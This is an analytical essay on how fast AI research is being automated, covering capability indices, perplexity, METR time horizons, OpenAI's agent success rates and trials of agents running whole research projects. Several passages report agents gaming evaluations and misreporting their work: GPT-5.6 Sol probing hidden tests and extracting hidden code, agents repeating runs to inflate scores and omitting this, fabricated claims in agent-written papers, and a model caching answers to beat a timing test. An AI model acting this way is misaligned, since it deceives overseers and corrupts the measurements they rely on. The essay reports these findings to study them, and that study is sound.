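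Benjamin Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. Companies usually automate the easiest parts of a job first, so the last quarter may take much longer to automate than the first.

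However, METR saw no evidence that limits on better methods, training compute, computing power for experiments, or data would become a significant bottleneck to the acceleration in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge how close any of the limits are.

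### What well-specified tasks leave out

Like other benchmarks, AECI favours tasks that are easy to mark, and it provides little information about whether a model can choose a worthwhile task. METR is less certain how far its estimate of a doubling applies to broader, less clearly defined tasks.

The omission could make progress look faster than it is. Companies train their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on tasks that a computer can mark, which also make good benchmarks. A company that doubles its reinforcement learning could see its index scores rise quickly while its models' judgement about research questions improves at the old pace. METR lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

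Claude's relative strengths probably have little effect on the measured pace of progress. Epoch AI found that Claude models do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores would predict. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks favour software, all of its models would score a few points higher, but the slope of the trend would change only if Claude's relative strengths changed over time. The gap in mathematics was large for earlier models and had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a small part of the recent rise may come from catching up in that subject.

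The index can also miss progress. In July, the unreleased Model 2 scored less than two points above a public model of the same date, a lead of about three weeks at the present pace. On Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and the newer Mythos 5 only 50.3%, according to thezvi. A company that cares most about research might find the difference between these models much larger than the index suggests. Anthropic may also have specialised Model 2 for internal work, which would have improved it on research tasks without improving it much in general.

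dprkay points out that researchers design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks. This could produce straight lines on the index regardless of the underlying progress. If so, a change in the slope might partly reflect a change in the benchmarks Anthropic used.

### Perplexity as a second measure

A measure that doesn't depend on marking tasks would help to check the result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post published on 22 November 2026. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen.

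Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, its log-perplexity over the two would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here about 2.8. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens, so lower values are better.

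Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pachocki reported the values in the first column below. The last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Model or ability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | 2.7 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.5 |
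| About 0.76 | A model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 2.1 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Range in which OpenAI expects further major abilities | 2.0 |

These differences look small compared with the differences in what the models can do. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Perplexity can therefore show that pretraining is improving faster, but not how much more useful the resulting models will be.

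OpenAI's curve shows a recent acceleration. In thezvi's reading of the graph, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. This agrees with METR's finding that progress sped up around the end of 2025, and it comes from a different company and a different kind of test.

It also shows how much an acceleration factor depends on the measure. Between 2023 and late 2025, models improved greatly through reasoning and reinforcement learning, neither of which affects the perplexity of the underlying model. An index of benchmark scores therefore rose quickly while perplexity barely changed. Because perplexity was improving at a rate near zero, any later improvement would count as a huge acceleration. A factor calculated from OpenAI's curve would therefore be a very poor measure of the speed of AI research as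 a whole.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. That data came from the company's own code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so the figures cannot be compared directly with another developer's.

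OpenAI also explains its acceleration differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The two companies may differ, or AI may have helped more with the later stages of training than with pretraining. But OpenAI's explanation is a reason to be cautious about the 80%, because it shows that a leading developer could speed up sharply in the same year largely for other reasons.

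Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor how AI behaves. But perplexity measures only pretraining, which thezvi thinks leaves out at least half of what matters. If the limit were on perplexity alone, a company could put more effort into reinforcement learning and keep improving its models without crossing it.

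## How long a task AI agents can finish

METR rates AI agents by the length of task they can finish. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and it has become the best-known measure of task continuity. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also published how often its agents finish the jobs its own researchers give them. Leading agents succeed about half the time at tasks that take people a full working day or more on METR's tests, but at jobs of roughly two hours at OpenAI.

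### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can check.

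METR then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The exponent b describes how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes. If the model's chance of finishing a task of length t is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon, then b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon, t/h is about 0.072 and (t/h)^b is 0.25, so b is about 0.53. The same curve gives the model's chance of finishing tasks of other lengths.

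| Success rate | Length of task for a person |
| --- | --- |
| 37% | 40 hours |
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 58% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of 14. The last row is only a calculation, because METR's tasks can't measure reliability that high. But the table shows that an agent with a 14.5-hour horizon is far from dependable on an afternoon's work, yet still has a fair chance of finishing a job that would take a person a week.

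An agent with a 50% success rate can also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, when the model had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the mixed third.

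The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent runs. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent can run for weeks without having a long horizon. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

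The total time agents run at OpenAI has grown much faster than any estimate of how long a task they can finish. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents there went from running for half an eight-hour workday per researcher per day to running for 5.7 workdays. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the lower figure to May and the higher one to October. By October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, so the total is weak evidence of how long a task any one agent can handle.

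### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting year. In January, METR (2026) found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year. The claim that the horizon doubles every four months roughly matches the rate since 2023.

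Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In the same update, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or dropped some of the old ones. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The change in tasks alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The next table gives METR's estimates for five models. The first three estimates date from January, before METR corrected an error in its fitting. That correction is probably why the estimate for Opus 4.6 is now 12 hours instead of 14.5.

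| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |

The intervals have widened because METR ran short of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The curve for Opus 4.6 is also so flat that an error of ten percentage points in the success rate around the 50% mark changes the horizon by a factor of more than two. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee adds that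 the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore be a statistical artefact.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some attempts it used trial submissions to discover the hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

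In May, on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters estimate the horizons of the much stronger models released since then from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five points on that index. If the same relationship held for Anthropic's version of the index, the horizon would double every four months at the company's old pace of 15 points a year, and every two months at its recent pace of 29 points a year.

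Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but it assumes that the old relation between points and hours holds well beyond the range METR could measure. In November, METR published an update with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found some abilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks extend the range that can be measured, but timing people on them is slow and expensive, so more of the human times will have to be estimated.

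### Real assignments at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI explained its method in September 2026. It used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had done what researchers asked in their sessions, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI updated the method and added more detail for its November report.

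Unlike METR's tasks, these are jobs that somebody wanted done. But the evidence is weaker in other ways, because the lengths are estimates and an AI judged the results. Leaving out unclear outcomes probably also favours work that is easy to check.

Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula converts these rates into rough horizons. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That would mean it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's horizon. On the same assumption, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizons are far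 shorter than the task lengths OpenAI reported.

In the months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The November rates, by contrast, are for work that agents finished on their own.

Success also varies a great deal with the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI with two more from the Russian report.

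| Work given to agents | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

For broader categories of task, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents do best at monitoring and explaining, and worst at building things that other systems will depend on. Task length may explain some of the difference, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter than coding tasks. The 29% rate for environments matters most for the speed of AI research, because companies train their next models in them.

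This spread makes the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. Suppose 30% of a researcher's requests are for monitoring and 70% are for serving code. At the rates in the table, agents complete 41% of them. If she learns what agents are good at and moves to an even split, they complete 52%, even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI warns that such shifts in requests may explain part of the rise. They could also hide some progress, since the company reports that its researchers now delegate more high-level and longer work than they did in January. A company could settle the question by giving each new model the same sample of old assignments.

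Whatever caused the success rate to double, the pace of progress did not double with it. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024 on its own version. The two versions use different benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but it does not suggest that progress has doubled in speed.

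Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes, compared with 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google has released data for only one period, so outsiders cannot tell how fast its figure is growing.

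### Criticism of the time horizon

METR describes the tasks behind its chart as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and it found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. It largely agrees with Nathan Witkin, who objects in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic. But engineers, investors and journalists often share the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large part of the workforce.

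METR has also measured part of the difference. In 2025 it gave an agent 18 real tasks from two of the open-source projects in its trial with software developers. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR (2025) scored the results with both automatic tests and human code review, and the agent did substantially worse under review. METR's *Notes* include a later finding that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

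Because the curve is so flat, rejections like these greatly shorten the horizon. Suppose reviewers turned down a third of an agent's passing work, whatever the length of the task. The agent would then have to pass the tests 75% of the time for half its work to be acceptable. On the February curve for Opus 4.6, that cuts the horizon from 14.5 hours to 1.8. If reviewers turned down half, the agent would have to pass every time, and no task would be short enough for that. But people's first drafts get turned down too, and METR points out that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so these calculations understate how useful the work would be in practice.

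Another reason for the gap is that METR's testers, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, start with no knowledge of the project. Someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR lists at ten hours might take the person who would normally do it one hour. There is also a small bias in the other direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. If the slowest people tend to give up, the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

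Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, objects to the 50% bar because few people would keep using a tool that failed half the time. METR defends the bar by arguing that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice of bar should matter much less for the growth trend than for the length of the horizon. This is a good answer for comparing models, but it doesn't help a manager decide which jobs to hand over, because even the 80% horizon may be too generous for that purpose.

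Naam's criticism is the most serious because it compares the tests with real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from the index are 33 times as long as the tasks agents manage at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A tenfold difference in familiarity with the code would explain much of the gap but not all of it. If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, forecasts that treat benchmark hours as working hours would be about 22 months early at METR's rate since 2023, but otherwise right.

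Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would be much worse for those forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The rough calculation above also shows hardly any change at 80% since March. However, the 80% mark is awkward to use for real assignments. Suppose 15% of requests are so vague, or depend on such unreliable tools, that no agent could complete them. An agent must then complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and most improvements in its ability to handle long tasks barely affect the result. Naam adjusts for such requests, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. At 50%, the OpenAI figures seem to be growing at close to METR's rate.

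Naam makes a strong case against treating METR's hours as the length of real research jobs that agents can complete. His case that real progress is much slower is weaker, since it relies on a few months of data from one company whose staff kept changing what they asked for.

In its November update, METR tries to measure some of what its critics say is missing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports public models' results on work relevant to AI research, including some new tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but its staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests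 useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and found the results unsurprising. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A small panel has to read every answer, and its members may disagree or change their standards from year to year. METR therefore can't measure progress as precisely on the abilities that matter most for research autonomy as it can on others.

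### From longer tasks to research without people

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which will require more than the ability to finish longer tasks.

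An agent would need, among other things, to notice its own mistakes. Suppose a project consists of ten jobs of four to eight hours, each of which has to succeed before the next can start. At OpenAI's 35% success rate, an agent working alone would get through all ten about once in 36,000 attempts, and at 80% about once in nine. If the agent could tell when a job had gone wrong and try again, with a fresh 35% chance each time, it would finish the project after an average of about 29 attempts at individual jobs. That would be expensive but possible. If some of the jobs were ones that agents fail every time, it would also have to recognise this and find another route.

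Neither METR's horizon nor OpenAI's success rates measure this ability, because both rely on outside checks of the agent's work. METR uses automatic tests, and OpenAI uses a classifier and the judgment of the researcher who asked for the work. OpenAI's staff report that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is also a warning, because an agent that looks for the easiest way to pass a test may do well on a benchmark, but in research there is often no test except the one the agent designs.

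An agent would also need to choose what to work on, which neither measure tests because people set all the tasks. Agents at OpenAI do little of this choosing. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text they produced. Researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights, and that another's idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

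These are recollections from a few staff, who may remember their own contributions best. But they suggest that the human lead in ideas has begun to shrink in one area. One of the researchers had no confidence that the lead would last.

Finally, an agent doing research alone would have to decide when to stop or change the question. Existing measures could count good judgement about this as failure. An agent that cancelled a badly planned experiment would not have completed the task, so it would get no credit on METR's tests and might get none from a classifier that checks whether it did what the researcher asked. Testing this judgement would require giving agents assignments that a good researcher would refuse or rewrite, and seeing whether they notice the problem.

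## Whole research projects given to AI agents

Researchers can test autonomy directly by giving an agent an unanswered research question and judging what it produces. The work is hard to grade because nobody has an answer to compare it with. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones.

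*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used better-informed reviewers. The team, led from Princeton with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. It gave an agent each paper's main question without the results, and the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

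### Two rejected papers

One project was to find out whether people can split an AI model's personality into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was to develop an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data, such as clinical records, is losing accuracy because new data no longer resemble the old, but ignores harmless changes. In both projects, the agent had to decide for itself which experiments would answer the question.

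Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, GPU time for experiments and access to the web. People stepped in three times, to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing.

The persona paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the tabular paper scored 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tabular paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

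The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired their own GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers also found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The projects failed somewhere between these sensible first ideas and the finished papers.

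### What went wrong along the way

The logs show that both agents committed far too early. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. It tried one, saw basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The tabular agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and never returned to any, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

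They rejected these ideas on poor evidence, mostly from small datasets they had picked by hand or generated artificially. Weak experiments often miss real effects. If each test had a 20% chance of detecting one, an agent with six good ideas would have about a one in four chance of rejecting all six.

The agents also had plenty of warning. Each could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to outside reviewing tools. The tabular agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. That reviewer pointed out that six failed statistics did not prove that nothing could work, which was also Nguyen's main objection. The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but it needed a better experiment or a different approach. The reviews pointed out serious faults among many trivial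 ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents' final reports cited one lenient tool's recommendation to accept early drafts.

The agents had enough money left to start again. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their credit. One agent declared its project complete hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both also forgot instructions as the days passed, and their papers ran onto a tenth page. The limit was nine, and NeurIPS can reject a paper unread for exceeding it.

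So the agents were better at finding faults in their research than at repairing them. That may help developers, who could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better research agents. But Kirgis and colleagues had only bad papers to test the reviewer on, so they can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

### How much two projects can show

Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions, which they had spent months on. Such bias could get a borderline paper rejected, but it is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2, especially since the AI reviewer found many of the same faults and had no competing paper of its own.

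The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time, and a good researcher with six days might also have failed to write a paper fit for NeurIPS, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents compare with people. The logs are better evidence, because a human researcher with most of the budget left and a string of bad reviews would probably have tried something else. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't simply report that the project had failed.

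Some of the organisers are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this view could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. They recruited co-authors with other views and published the reviews. They released the agent's detailed logs for the persona project, but not for the tabular one, whose original paper was not yet public. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions.

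One reader of the team's essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, replied that the experiment had tested the model together with OpenClaw. Tracking a budget, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the surrounding software as on the model. Two thirds of the collaborators had also said beforehand that the software might explain a failure.

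The team had already repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex instead of OpenClaw. This agent did clearly better at finding data, choosing a dataset with real changes on which to test its alarm. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly. It also ended with a negative result and no original contribution. This makes the software a less likely explanation, though the team had put less effort into adapting Codex than into adapting OpenClaw.

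The models are the most dated part of the experiment, as developers have since released several stronger ones. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Trials with newer models

In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a trial in which Epoch AI asked agents, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the researchers' paper and could not use the internet. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours.

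Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to have copied earlier techniques. After correcting for the slower training and excluding gains that came from breaking the rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average, even if the method has no effect. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

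Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, but they still fell short of it. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 began to build the same method but gave up after several negative experiments. Since the method is known to work, this was a clear case of an agent dropping a good idea too soon. The reviewers of the shadow projects had suspected this mistake but could not confirm it. Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the paper's full text.

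The comparison is harsh in that Owen and Bye measured the agents against a human success, while many human projects never produce a publishable method. It also covers only one method, and the agents might have done better or worse on another.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial outside AI research. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. About half of the projects had no single number to improve, so the agent had to work out which experiment would settle the question.

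Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions. The agents had no time limit but spent an average of about 14 hours on each paper. Lee and colleagues saw familiar weaknesses in the records. The agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned a failing approach, and reduced the scope of the project without saying so.

A more basic problem was that 114 of the papers failed an integrity check. The most common faults were claims about work the agent had never done, descriptions that did not match the code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. One such fault was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 papers were not necessarily mostly invented. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. This suggests that newer models report their work more accurately, but *Beyond fabrication* (2026),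 a related study of these papers, notes that GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. Its lead is therefore doubtful, because a model may miss the kinds of error it makes.

Kirgis and colleagues found no such misreporting in the two final papers. Assistant agents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. Such an instruction may therefore prevent some misreporting, but it did not improve the agents' choice of experiments.

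Researchers have published little about how the latest models perform on whole research projects. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. Epoch AI is a research organisation that doesn't train frontier models, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI research.

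### Projects that come with a score

Agents do far better when a program can score each attempt. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks in the summer. The agents had to train better models, speed up programs, solve puzzles or write fast code for graphics chips. They started from working but deliberately weak code and had 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A program scored the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting code and an expert's solution.

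Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average score of 0.74. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.24 on average scores, but only 0.12 when Li and colleagues counted the best of three attempts. Weaker models could often find a good solution, but not reliably. A company with an automatic score can work around this by running an agent three times and keeping the best result, but in a project like the shadow evaluations, it would have to read three papers and decide which to believe.

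Nearly all the agents could turn an idea into working code. They varied more in how quickly they found a productive direction and how well they kept their progress. On the tasks closest to AI research, which involved training models, the agents produced working code most reliably but were worst at keeping their gains and recovering from setbacks.

Li and colleagues also restarted agents about halfway through a task, keeping their code but erasing their notes and memory. For six of the seven models, the next version of the code was worse on average than when the agents kept their memory, so they had been learning from their experiments. In a minority of cases, memory made the results worse because it preserved a wrong conclusion or kept the agent on an inferior approach. Something similar may have happened in the shadow evaluations, where early rejections shaped the rest of the project.

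To see how original the agents were, Li and colleagues examined the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Only three contained a new approach, and none of these came from the two highest-scoring models. Another 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a standard calculation, but instead it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run.

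The count of three may be slightly low, because Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions and people checked only those it marked as new. The tasks also did not reward originality, so an agent that can score well with known methods has little reason to look for new ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents work more like engineering optimisers than like autonomous researchers.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* shows how quickly such optimisers are improving. The company, which provides computing for AI, ran 18 models a total of 153 times on the same task, which was to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table gives the best results of six of the models.

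| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps in the whole run | Share of gap to human record closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 ran for almost nine days and Opus 4.8 for three, which explains part of the difference in the last column. But Fable 5 was already well ahead after 24 hours. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8, which the newer Fable 5 has clearly beaten, at least on scored work.

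No run produced a fundamentally new method, and most of the models found mostly the same good ideas. The stronger models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests before deciding, and they retried earlier failed ideas in the improved program. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made things worse individually but helped together. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar difference on an image-recognition task, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule and only Fable 5 managed to add new ideas to the strongest existing solution.

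This behaviour was missing from the shadow evaluations. Newer models can evidently return to a rejected idea when a score shows that they have stopped making progress. It is less clear whether they would do so when their only feedback is a critical review, and Fable 5.1's early retreat in Epoch AI's trial is some evidence that they wouldn't.

Anthropic gave its agents a somewhat more open project, which was to find out how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. On the company's scale, 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

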